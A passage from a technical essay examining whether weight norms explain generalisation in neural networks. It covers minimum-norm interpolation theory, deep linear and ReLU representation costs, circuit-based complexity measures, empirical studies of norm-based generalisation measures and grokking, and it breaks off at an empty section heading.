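With order $d^3$ examples, the minimum-norm fit learns parity once we clip its outputs to between $-1$ and 1. The width-free bound gives the same scaling, because with norm of order $d$ and inputs of length $\sqrt d$ the bound is of order $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, which becomes small when $n$ is well above $d^3$. Ardeshir and colleagues leave open what happens between roughly $d^2$ and $d^3$ examples.

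### A theory for uniformly convex norms

A general theory of minimum-norm fits would ideally cover all these cases. In March 2026, Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, gave one for norms whose unit ball is sufficiently round. A norm is 2-uniformly convex with constant $t>0$ if all functions $f$ and $g$ satisfy

$$\left\|\frac{f+g}2\right\|^2+t\left\|\frac{f-g}2\right\|^2\le\frac{\|f\|^2+\|g\|^2}2 .$$

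If $f$ and $g$ both have norm 1, their midpoint therefore lies inside the unit ball, and further inside the more they differ. Kernel norms satisfy this with $t=1$, by the parallelogram law, and the $\ell_p$ norm does with $t=p-1$ for $1<p\le2$.

Kur and Bizeul split the expected squared error into a part caused by the label noise and a structural part, which remains after averaging the fit over that noise. For a target of norm 1 and noise of variance 1, they bound the structural part by $G/t$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the shape of the unit ball. Here $G$ is the ball's Gaussian complexity, a version of Rademacher complexity with Gaussian numbers in place of random signs. The theorem also requires regularity conditions, and it assumes that fitting pure noise takes a larger norm than fitting the target, which is true for the variation norm.

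But the variation norm is not 2-uniformly convex. Let $f$ and $g$ be two neurons of norm 1 with different creases. As the comparison with kernels showed, $f+g$ and $f-g$ both have norm 2, so $(f+g)/2$ and $(f-g)/2$ both have norm 1. The inequality becomes $1+t\le1$, which fails for every $t>0$. Two coordinate vectors give the same counterexample for the $\ell_1$ norm. The theorem therefore does not apply to minimum-norm ReLU networks.

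Kur and Bizeul conjecture that a weaker condition, cotype 2, is enough in a suitable coordinate system. Cotype 2 requires that for any functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$, the average of $\|\pm f_1\pm\dots\pm f_m\|^2$ over all choices of signs is at least a fixed multiple of $\sum_i\|f_i\|^2$. The $\ell_1$ norm meets this condition. The variation norm for functions on all of $\mathbb R^d$ with a free skip connection also meets it if we ignore affine parts, because each function then corresponds to a unique symmetric measure whose total weight is the function's norm. A proof of the conjecture would still not bound the noise part of the error.

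A small change in the norm can greatly change the error due to noise. For a suitable $p$ just above 1, the $\ell_p$ and $\ell_1$ norms of any vector in $d$ dimensions differ by at most a constant factor. Kur and Bizeul show that, when $d$ is well above $n$, this error falls as a power of $n$ for the $\ell_p$ norm, but as $1/\log(d/n)$ for $\ell_1$. So when labels are noisy, we may learn little about gradient descent's error from knowing that it ends near the minimum norm, whereas with exact labels an interpolant within ten times the minimum norm keeps the same convergence rate.

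### Stopping short of an exact fit

Training does not have to fit noisy labels exactly. Joshi and colleagues point out that balancing the training error against the norm leads to the best possible error as $n$ grows, and Parhi and Nowak's near-optimal rates are for networks trained this way. Donhauser and colleagues also recommend penalised methods over exact fits for noisy data.

Training may also stop short of an exact fit when no penalty is used. Mallinar and colleagues found that a network trained on handwritten digits for a single pass was benign, while the same architecture trained to an exact fit was tempered. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) gives a one-input example with noisy labels in which gradient descent cannot converge to any exact fit unless its step size is at most of order $1/n^2$. This agrees with the calculation at the start of the section,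 because stability at step size $\eta$ limits a weighted total change in slope to about $1/\eta$, and fitting the noise requires a total of order $n^2$.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts that the smallest norm among exact fits is the wrong target when labels are noisy. The penalty strength or stopping time has to suit the amount of noise, so it usually has to be tuned on separate data. If the penalty shrinks towards zero on a fixed data set, the fit approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, including its spikes. A tuned penalty therefore explains why a network that does not fit the noise predicts well, but not why one that fits noisy labels exactly often still predicts tolerably. The objection matters less for data with almost no label noise.

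With fewer than about $d^2/\sqrt{\log d}$ examples, penalising the norm does not help a network learn parity, however strong the penalty. A penalised fit never has a larger norm than the minimum-norm exact fit, and Ardeshir and colleagues prove that, with so few examples, no function with a norm that small approximates parity well.

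## Does the account carry over to networks with more than two layers?

Weight decay gives a norm for two-layer ReLU networks because a neuron's output and its penalty have the same degree in the weights. In a deeper network, the output contains products of more weights while the penalty is still a sum of squares, so the degrees differ. The effect is clearest in linear networks, because their representation cost has an exact formula.

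### Deep linear networks

A linear network of depth $L$ multiplies its input by $L$ weight matrices in turn, so it computes $f(x)=Ax$ with $A=W_L\cdots W_1$. Let the penalty be $\frac1L\sum_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F^2$, which for $L=2$ is the penalty used so far. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the smallest penalty among all networks that compute $A$ is

$$\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L}.$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which $A$ stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions.

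For a $1\times1$ matrix $s$, the formula follows from the inequality of means. If $L$ numbers have product $s$, the average of their squares is at least $|s|^{2/L}$, with equality when all have the same magnitude. A larger matrix can send each of its perpendicular directions through a separate chain of $L$ equal weights, so the minimum is no higher than the formula. It is also no lower. By a theorem of Horn on the singular values of products,

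$$\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L}\le\sum_i\prod_{\ell=1}^L\sigma_i(W_\ell)^{2/L},$$

and the inequality of means, applied to each $i$, shows that the right-hand side is at most the penalty.

At $L=2$ the formula gives the trace norm. As $L$ grows, $\sigma^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every non-zero $\sigma$, so the sum approaches the rank.

Suppose we know that both diagonal entries of a $2\times2$ matrix are 1, and want to predict the other two. If both of these equal $x$, with $|x|\le1$, the singular values are $1+x$ and $1-x$.

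| Off-diagonal entries | Singular values | Cost at $L=2$ | Cost at $L=4$ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 2 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

At $L=2$ all these completions minimise the penalty. At $L=4$ only $x=1$ and $x=-1$, which have rank 1, give the smallest penalty, $\sqrt2$. Their average, $x=0$, has penalty 2. If the penalty were convex, the average of two optimal fits would also be optimal, so the penalty at $L=4$ is not convex.

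Several papers build on this preference for low rank. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) derives error bounds for linear networks that range from norm-based to parameter-counting. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) studies networks with one ReLU layer and $L-1$ linear ones. Its theory predicts that, under weight decay, extra linear layers make the fitted function closer to constant in all but a few directions, and small experiments support this. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) uses the same formula to explain grokking, in which a network starts to predict well long after it has fitted its training data. For ReLU networks, its theorems apply only once the pattern of active neurons has stopped changing.

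### The gauge of a deep ReLU network

In 2024, *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* described characterising the representation cost beyond two layers as an ongoing effort. There is still no counterpart to the Radon formula, but Ongie and Parhi have worked out some of the geometry. They apply their general construction to ReLU networks with $L$ layers of weights, the penalty above and unpenalised biases.

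Let $R_L(f)$ be the resulting cost. Multiplying every weight matrix by $\alpha^{1/L}$, and adjusting the biases to match, multiplies the output by $\alpha$ and the penalty by $\alpha^{2/L}$. The cost therefore has degree $2/L$, and the quantity

$$G_L(f)=R_L(f)^{L/2}$$

doubles when $f$ doubles. It is the gauge of the set of functions whose cost is at most 1.

Placing two networks side by side adds their penalties, so $R_L(f+g)\le R_L(f)+R_L(g)$. Raising the costs to the power $L/2$ weakens this to

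$$G_L(f+g)\le 2^{L/2-1}\left(G_L(f)+G_L(g)\right).$$

The extra factor is 1 at $L=2$, 2 at $L=4$ and 16 at $L=10$. Ongie and Parhi prove that for $L>2$, with at least two inputs and two outputs, $G_L$ violates the ordinary triangle inequality, so it is not a norm and the set it scales is not convex.

The proof averages two functions of cost 1. With two inputs and two outputs, they can be

$$f_1(x)=\bigl(\max(0,x_1+1),\,0\bigr),\qquad f_2(x)=\bigl(0,\,\max(0,x_2+1)\bigr).$$

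A chain of $L$ weights, all equal to 1, computes either function. Near the origin, the average $h$ of the two functions halves both coordinates and adds a constant, so it shrinks areas to a quarter of their original size.

A network needs some minimum cost to do this. Near almost every input, a ReLU network acts as a linear network with some neurons switched off. A weight matrix $W$ multiplies the area of a flat patch by at most

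$$\sigma_1\sigma_2\le\tfrac12(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)\le\tfrac12\|W\|_F^2,$$

and switching neurons off never increases the area. Multiplying these bounds over all layers and using the inequality of means shows that a network of cost $R$ multiplies areas by at most $(R/2)^L$. For $h$ this gives $(R/2)^L\ge\tfrac14$, so

$$R_L(h)\ge2^{1-2/L}.$$

The bound is 1 at $L=2$, as convexity requires, but $\sqrt2$ at $L=4$, so at $L=4$ the average lies outside the set that contains $f_1$ and $f_2$. Ongie and Parhi also show that the bound on areas holds for limits of networks. They credit the initial proof of non-convexity to an AI model, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and rewrote it with help from another, Claude Fable 5.

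Without convexity, the dual certificates that proved a two-layer network has minimum norm are no longer available in general. Bounds based on matching random signs are less affected, because a set and its convex hull match random signs equally well. The proof also does not cover networks with a single output, which cannot preserve area. Ongie and Parhi leave open the possibility that $G_L$ might still be within a constant factor of some norm.

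### Width, depth and rank

One result from the two-layer theory does carry over to deeper networks. With $n$ training examples, Ongie and Parhi prove that some minimiser of the penalised loss over the whole function space is a network with at most $n^2$ neurons in each hidden layer. The bound does not depend on the depth or the number of outputs.

The proof removes neurons one layer at a time. A hidden layer and the weights on either side of it form a two-layer network, whose outputs feed the next layer. For two-layer networks, the bound was $n$ times the number of outputs. The next layer may have far more than $n$ neurons, but the matrix of their inputs on the training data has only $n$ columns, so its rank is at most $n$. This rank replaces the number of outputs, which gives a bound of $n^2$ neurons per layer. With 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion neurons per layer, so the bound guarantees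 nothing about networks of practical width.

Adding a layer never removes a function from the space. To add one, we can split each output $t$ into $\max(0,t)$ and $\max(0,-t)$ and subtract them in the new layer. For $D$ outputs, this gives

$$(L+1)\,R_{L+1}(f)\le 2\bigl(L\,R_L(f)+D\bigr).$$

Adding a third layer enlarges the space of functions, as the pyramid showed. With up to 11 inputs, three-layer networks can compute every continuous function with finitely many linear pieces. Ongie and Parhi do not know whether each further layer adds more functions to the space, or whether enough layers would give every function of bounded slope a finite cost.

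For very deep networks, earlier work gives approximate values of the cost. If $f$ has finitely many linear pieces, its cost for large $L$ lies between two versions of rank:

- The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output moves as we vary the input near a typical point.
- The bottleneck rank is the smallest $r$ for which $f$ can first reduce its input to $r$ numbers and then compute the output from them, with both steps continuous and piecewise linear.

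If a function reduces 100 inputs to three numbers and then computes its output from them, the limit is at most 3, however many pieces the two steps have. The limit is low for functions that pass information through a few numbers, but it does not measure most other kinds of complexity. Ongie and Parhi extend the lower bound to their completed function space, but it is not known whether the upper bound also extends.

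### When training sends every norm to infinity

The results so far concern an explicit penalty. To study training without one, Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, use a matrix with one missing entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix}w&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A linear network of depth $L\ge2$ learns the three known entries from small initial weights, and its prediction for the fourth is $w$. Every norm grows without limit as $|w|$ does, so if training minimised a norm, $w$ would stay bounded. The formula for deep linear networks has its smallest value at $w=0$ for every depth. Both singular values are then 1, and the formula gives 2. At $w=10$ the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the formula gives about 10.2 for $L=2$ and 3.5 for $L=4$.

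Gradient flow can behave quite differently. Razin and Cohen assume that adjacent layers start balanced, as small random weights approximately are. The determinant of the product matrix then never changes sign, because its singular values cannot reach zero in finite time. But every perfect fit has determinant $-1$. If the determinant starts positive, training can only approach a perfect fit by sending $|w|$ to infinity. For example, once all three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, a positive determinant requires

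$$|w|>\frac{0.99^2}{0.01}\approx98.$$

As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the matrix therefore grows without limit. One singular value becomes negligible compared with the other, so the matrix approaches rank 1. In this example, minimising a norm conflicts with minimising the rank, and training favours low rank.

The theorem covers only runs in which the determinant starts positive, which has probability one half under the usual random initialisations. It also assumes that the loss goes to zero, which Razin and Cohen prove only for $L=2$ with the product starting at a small multiple of the identity. In their experiments, $|w|$ grew as the loss fell, most strongly with three or more layers. The zero entry in the matrix need not be exactly zero. If it is 0.01, a perfect fit with a positive determinant needs $w>100$, while the smallest trace norm among all perfect fits is still 2.

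Ongie and Parhi present their non-convexity theorem as a mathematical justification for the view that norms may not explain deep learning. But the theorem and the matrix example have different causes. The example already works at $L=2$, where weight decay gives the convex trace norm and a vanishing penalty would select $w=0$. Norms fail to explain the example because training omits the penalty, and they would fail even if weight decay gave a norm at every depth.

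Razin and Cohen suggest viewing implicit bias as minimising rank, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) develops the same view. In further experiments, they factorised tensors (arrays with more than two indices), which corresponds to training a certain kind of non-linear network. Gradient descent again tended to find low-rank solutions. These networks multiply their neurons' outputs together instead of using ReLUs, so the evidence for ordinary networks is indirect.

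### Circuits in place of neurons

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, recovers an approximately convex measure by changing both the architecture and the penalty. The paper starts by measuring how hard a function is to compute with a Boolean circuit, which takes inputs in binary and combines them using AND, OR and NOT gates. For a rate $\gamma>0$, let $\|f\|_{M^\gamma}$ be the smallest $c$ such that, for every $\epsilon>0$, some circuit with at most $(c/\epsilon)^\gamma$ gates approximates $f$ with root-mean-square error at most $\epsilon$. At $\gamma=3$, halving the error may take eight times as many gates.

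Jacot proves that for $\gamma>2$ there is a constant $c_\gamma$ such that

$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^mf_i\Bigr\|_{M^\gamma}\le c_\gamma\sum_{i=1}^m\|f_i\|_{M^\gamma}$$

for any number of functions $m$. This measure is therefore within a constant factor of a genuine norm, the gauge of the convex hull of its unit ball.

The threshold of 2 comes from random sampling. We can approximate the average of many functions by averaging a random selection of them, but an error of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. Sampling many crude circuits and then adding corrections from more accurate ones takes fewer gates. The corrections get smaller as the accuracy rises, so we need fewer samples of them. When $\gamma>2$, the few most accurate circuits account for most of the gates, and the average needs only a constant factor more gates than a single function. When $\gamma<2$, the roughly $1/\epsilon^2$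 crude circuits account for most of the gates. Jacot calls $\gamma>2$ the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime, after the standard name for random sampling.

Jacot constructs a countable dictionary whose elements are whole circuits instead of single neurons. Each circuit is evaluated on a grid, and the values between grid points are filled in by interpolation. Up to constants and small changes in the rate, the dictionary's convex hull matches the set of functions that have both a small circuit measure and limited roughness. A greedy method could add one circuit at a time, as the Frank–Wolfe method adds neurons, but the number of candidate circuits grows exponentially with circuit size.

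To connect circuits with networks, Jacot uses residual networks, or ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The penalty is also new. In simplified form, it multiplies the size of each weight by the output's sensitivity to that weight, and adds up the results:

$$\sum_i|\theta_i|\,\left\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\right\|.$$

If this sum is $S$, a heuristic calculation suggests that we can delete all but about $S^2/\epsilon^2$ of the weights at random, rescale the rest, and change the output by only $\epsilon$. A network with a small sum therefore behaves like a small circuit, even if it has many weights. The theorem uses a more complicated version that limits how errors spread through the layers. That version is not exactly convex, because the bound on the size of the sum of two functions of size 1 is $2^{3/2}\approx2.8$ instead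 of 2.

Write $\|f\|_{R^\omega}$ for the resulting measure on functions. It is finite if, for every $\epsilon$, some ResNet approximates $f$ to within $\epsilon$ with a penalty of at most order $\epsilon^{1-\omega}$. For every $\omega>1$ and small $\delta>0$, Jacot's main theorem states that, up to constants,

$$\|f\|_{M^{2\omega+\delta}}+\|f\|_{C^{1/\omega}}\;\lesssim\;\|f\|_{R^\omega}\;\lesssim\;\|f\|_{M^{\omega-\delta}}+\|f\|_{C^{1/(\omega-\delta)}}.$$

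The terms $\|f\|_{C^\alpha}$ measure roughness by comparing changes in $f$ with the distance between inputs, raised to the power $\alpha$. They are needed because a circuit can compute a sharp step with very few gates, but a ResNet with a limited penalty cannot represent a jump. The circuit measure on the right is also stricter than the one on the left, because it uses the largest error over all inputs and penalises circuits with many layers.

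The exponents on the two sides differ by a factor of 2. If circuits with $\epsilon^{-3}$ gates can approximate $f$, the theorem provides ResNets with a small penalty, but converting these back only guarantees circuits with about $\epsilon^{-6}$ gates. At $\epsilon=0.1$, that is a million gates instead of a thousand. Minimising the ResNet penalty therefore finds a circuit whose size is, at worst, roughly the square of the smallest possible.

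The gap also weakens the guarantee for new data. When the labels are noiseless and the fitted function has bounded circuit measure, Jacot bounds the mean squared error by order $n^{-2/(2+\gamma)}$, up to logarithms. Halving this bound takes about 6 times as much data at $\gamma=3$, but 16 times as much at $\gamma=6$. Jacot thinks the gap may matter only for functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps. For a chain of smooth functions, where each step has its own number of inputs $d$ and derivatives $k$, the guaranteed rate is the largest value of $(d+3)/k$, compared with an optimal $d/k$. If $d=9$ and $k=3$ at every step, the guaranteed rate is 4 and the optimal rate is 3.

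Jacot cites an early scaling law for language models as evidence that real tasks lie in the convex regime. The error in that law falls as $n^{-0.095}$, which Jacot converts to a rate of about 18. The conversion treats the upper bound on the error as if it were exact, so the evidence is only suggestive. More importantly, the ResNet penalty is not weight decay, and nobody has proved that gradient descent minimises it. Jacot hopes to use the approximate convexity for such a proof, and expects the main difficulty to be showing that training escapes saddle points.

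### Short Boolean formulas

In the University of Oxford thesis *Generalisation and optimisation in neural networks*, Mingard (2025) connects weight decay itself with a measure of computation, for a more restricted kind of network. Mingard studies a discrete model of fully connected networks and proves that the model's architectures correspond one-to-one with Boolean formulas in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula joins conditions by OR, and each condition joins inputs or their negations by AND. For example, "exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is true" becomes "($x$ and not $y$) or (not $x$ and $y$)".

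In this model, the length of the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest weight norm of any network that computes it. Weight decay therefore penalises formula length, and Mingard finds that it significantly improves generalisation. Even before training, randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short formulas.

Whether a function counts as simple still depends on the building blocks. The shortest formula of this kind for the parity of $d$ inputs lists all $2^{d-1}$ input combinations with the right parity, or 512 for $d=10$. By contrast, the variation norm of a two-layer ReLU network that computes parity grows only in proportion to $d$.

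## Do weight norms predict test error in networks that people train?

The theorems so far concern the representation cost, which is the smallest weight penalty among all the networks that compute a given function. Nobody knows how to calculate that minimum for a large deep network, so experimenters measure the weights that training produced. The penalty on those weights is an upper bound on the representation cost, and it can be much larger than that cost.

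### What experimenters measure

Three quantities appear in most of the experiments:

- The parameter norm is the length of the vector of all the weights. Its square is the weight-decay penalty, up to a constant. Rescaling one ReLU layer against the next changes this norm but not the function.
- The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, squares these products, adds them up and takes the square root. Such a rescaling leaves it unchanged.
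- The spectral product multiplies together the largest singular value of every layer, and the same rescaling also leaves it unchanged.

The path norm in these experiments differs from the variation norm, even for two layers. With one output and no biases, the path norm is $\left(\sum_j a_j^2\|w_j\|^2\right)^{1/2}$, while the variation norm is the sum of the products $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$. Replacing a neuron whose product is $c$ with 100 copies whose products are each $c/100$ lowers the path norm from $c$ to $c/10$ without changing the function. A wide network can therefore have a small path norm and still compute a function with a large variation norm.

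Most modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the signals that reach them to a standard mean and spread. These layers weaken the link between weights and functions further, because multiplying the weights just before such a layer by 10 has no effect on the function. If every trained weight comes before a normalisation layer, the network is scale-invariant, and we can shrink all its weights towards zero without changing its outputs. Every function it can compute then has a representation cost of zero, so we cannot use this cost to distinguish good functions from bad ones.

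### The first large comparisons

In 2019 Jiang, Neyshabur and others compared more than 40 measures across over 10,000 trained networks. Two of the measures combined a weight norm with sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these two measures scored 0.360 and 0.398 on a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Removing the norm from the formulas barely changed the scores.

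Dziugaite and others ran a second large comparison in 2020. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, conclude from the two studies that no single measure explains generalisation under every change to the training procedure.

Also in 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter objected to the kind of theorem behind norm bounds. Such a theorem covers a whole class of networks, so the worst network in the class limits how strong the guarantee can be. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed problems where the guarantee is almost worthless even when the class includes only networks that gradient descent reaches, all of which have low test error. Their objection applies to guarantees, so a norm could still correlate with test error in practice.

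### Similar test errors, very different norms

Zhang and Louis tested whether weight norms stay stable when test error does. They trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on 100 to 50,000 FashionMNIST images of clothing, and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate (the step size).

With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around $0.1$ and did not fall steadily. With Adam at 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases. Zhang and Louis divide the norm by $\sqrt n$, which explains some of the decline, but only a factor of 22 over this range.

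The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training label. At a learning rate of 0.01, it slowly declined from about 500 under stochastic gradient descent and rose from about 0.01 to 1 under Adam.

Fitting random labels takes a large norm in the two-layer theory, so corrupted labels should be an easy test of whether norms predict test error. Zhang and Louis trained on 10,000 images with varying shares of wrong labels. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm was close to zero and rose with the share of wrong labels. At a learning rate of 0.001, it was between $10^4$ and $10^5$ and fell as that share increased. These results don't contradict the two-layer theorem, which concerns the variation norm, but they show that the path norm is a poor substitute for the variation norm here.

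These examples show how much a norm can vary. To measure how much it usually varies, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then calculated the typical ratio between the norms of two networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point.

| Measure | Typical ratio within a pair |
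|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.2 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 4.1 |
| Spectral product | about $10^{28}$ |

The typical path norm differs by a factor of three, far less than in the examples above. One reason may be that these runs stopped soon after fitting the data, while those in the earlier examples continued. A factor of 3.7 per layer over 50 layers is enough to produce the huge figure for the spectral product.

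Stability alone does not make a good measure. The number of weights has a perfect stability score because it is the same in every run, but fails to explain generalisation for the reasons given in the first section. Zhang and Louis accept this. They also consider the objection that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since the optimiser affects which function the network learns. They reply that the measure should change when the network's predictions change, and not otherwise.

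They prefer a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels, which they estimate from the infinite-width limit. This bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty, while a bound calculated from the parameter norm gave nearly the same values for all three. But the probability-based bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it cannot explain why one way of training the same network works better than another.

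### Weight decay as a learning-rate schedule

In a scale-invariant network, two training runs can produce the same function at every step although their norms grow further and further apart. The argument is short for plain gradient descent. Since $L(cw)=L(w)$ for every $c>0$, the gradient at $cw$ is $1/c$ times the gradient at $w$. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, each step is

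$$w_{t+1}=(1-\lambda\eta)\,w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

Let $\alpha=1-\lambda\eta$ and define $v_t=w_t/\alpha^t$. Dividing the equation by $\alpha^{t+1}$ gives

$$v_{t+1}=v_t-\eta\,\alpha^{-2t-1}\,\nabla L(v_t).$$

This is gradient descent without weight decay, with a learning rate that grows exponentially. $v_t$ and $w_t$ always point in the same direction, so networks with these weights compute the same function. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, $v_t$ is about 148 times as long as $w_t$ after 100,000 steps.

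Zhang and Louis prove a version of a 2019 result by Li and Arora that covers momentum and a range of schedules. When they used these schedules to train a scale-invariant network to classify MNIST digits, the path norm and the norm-based bounds rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%.

Weight decay therefore affects such a network through the size of the training steps. Because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, each step turns the weight vector by an angle proportional to $\eta/\|w\|^2$. The gradient is also at right angles to $w$, so plain gradient descent increases $\|w\|$ at every step, and its effective step size keeps falling. Weight decay counteracts this, so it can change which function the network learns, and therefore the test error, even though every function has the same representation cost.

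### Norms together with sharpness

Cheng and colleagues tested whether norms predict the gap between test loss and training loss better when paired with sharpness, keeping the two as separate measures. For each of several architectures, they trained 48 to 60 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum settings, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01.

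Their best sharpness measure is the average rise in training loss when they add large random noise to each weight, about half the weight's size. They also measured the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average output over the classes. They call this the function norm, but it is unrelated to the variation norm, so "output size" is a clearer name here.

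The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gap that a linear fit accounts for. ResNet18, VGG13 and WideResNet are convolutional networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. ViT is an image transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. ResNet18 and VGG13 were trained on CIFAR-10, and WideResNet and ViT on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Network | Parameter norm | Path norm | Sharpness | Sharpness and parameter norm | Sharpness and output size |
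|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| VGG13 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| ViT | 0.77 | – | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ResNet18, no normalisation | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| VGG13, no normalisation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| WideResNet, no normalisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
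| ViT, no normalisation | 0.01 | – | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The parameter norm predicts the gap fairly well in all four networks with normalisation layers, and badly in the four without. If a small norm mattered because it made the function simple, I would expect the opposite, since normalisation allows the scale of the weights to change without changing the function. Cheng and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay keeps the scales of the layers balanced, which would make the parameter norm more meaningful. Alternatively, the norm in networks with normalisation may mostly reflect the learning rate and weight decay, which affect the gap through the effective step size. The results cannot show which explanation is right, because the experiment varied all the training settings together.

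Without normalisation, larger parameter norms sometimes went with smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of the expected relationship. This happened for VGG13 and ViT when the fit controlled for sharpness.

The parameter norm is also unreliable for comparing different architectures. Cheng and colleagues pooled 152 networks of four kinds, trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent. They looked at pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and a lower norm, and so should have had the smaller generalisation gap. With the parameter norm, this prediction was wrong for 29.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With output size in place of the parameter norm, it was wrong for 2.1%.

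The path norm was the best single predictor for ResNet18 and VGG13 with normalisation, but its accuracy depended heavily on the optimiser. For ResNet18, the path norm and sharpness together ordered 8.6% of pairs wrongly under stochastic gradient descent and 29.3% under AdamW.

Output size has an advantage as a predictor here because the gap is measured in loss, which is higher when a network makes mistakes confidently. Doubling all the outputs of a network that fits its training data leaves its test accuracy unchanged, but roughly doubles the loss on every test image that it gets badly wrong. A network with larger outputs can therefore have a larger gap without making more mistakes. The parameter norm may benefit in the same way, since larger weights in the final layer produce larger outputs. These results are weaker evidence about the share of images that a network gets wrong than about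 the gap in loss.

Cheng and colleagues also point out that a quantity can be a useful penalty without being a good predictor of test error. Penalising the weights may improve each network even if the network with the smallest weights is not the best in a large and varied collection. To learn how the norm affects test error, we need experiments that change it.

A related question is whether a training method acts like a norm penalty at all. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the penalty whose gradient would cancel the remaining gradient of the training loss. They use this method to estimate how much dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, behaves like weight decay in deep networks. A close match between the gradients does not prove that the penalty would reproduce the trained network.

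### Lowering the norm after a perfect fit

Grokking, the delayed generalisation mentioned in the previous section, comes close to such an experiment. A typical task is modular addition, in which a network must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a fixed number. The network trains on some of the pairs $(a,b)$ and soon fits them all, but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its test accuracy rises to near 100%.

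*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) argues that weight decay drives this second stage by moving the network along the set of perfect fits in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. The simplest example is a model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ that learns ordinary addition from one example, $1+1=2$. It starts at $(w_1,w_2)=(-1,1)$. The loss pushes both weights equally, so the model moves to about $(0,2)$. It now fits the example but computes $3+1$ as 2.

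The loss has no further effect on the difference $w_2-w_1$, but a penalty of $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ shrinks it in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The weights therefore move towards $(1,1)$, the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which adds correctly. Reducing the difference a hundredfold takes about 23 units of time for $\lambda=0.1$ and 230 for $\lambda=0.01$, so weaker weight decay lengthens the delay.

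Musat proves that something similar happens in larger networks. Near the set of weights that fit the training data perfectly, the gradient of the loss is almost at right angles to the set. It pulls the weights back towards the set but hardly moves them along it, so weight decay determines their movement along the set. The proof assumes squared error, a network that varies smoothly with its weights, infinitely small steps and a vanishing penalty. Musat notes that Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir independently reached a very similar result. Neither the smoothness assumption nor the result holds exactly for ReLU networks. A path that always reduces the norm can also still end at a local minimum.

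Musat also simulated the second stage alone, for a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons and addition modulo 37. The simulation used 70% of the pairs for training. At each step it gave the second layer the smallest weights that fit these pairs exactly, and adjusted the first layer's weights to reduce the total weight-decay penalty. Training error was zero throughout, but test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000.

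I find this more convincing than the correlations. The procedure only lowered the penalty, keeping the outputs on the training data fixed, and the predictions on new pairs went from useless to perfect. For two-layer ReLU networks, the minimum of this penalty gives a gauge. But modular addition has exact labels and a rule that small weights can express. The parity example showed that a minimum-norm fit can predict badly even when the labels are exact.

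### When another norm does the work

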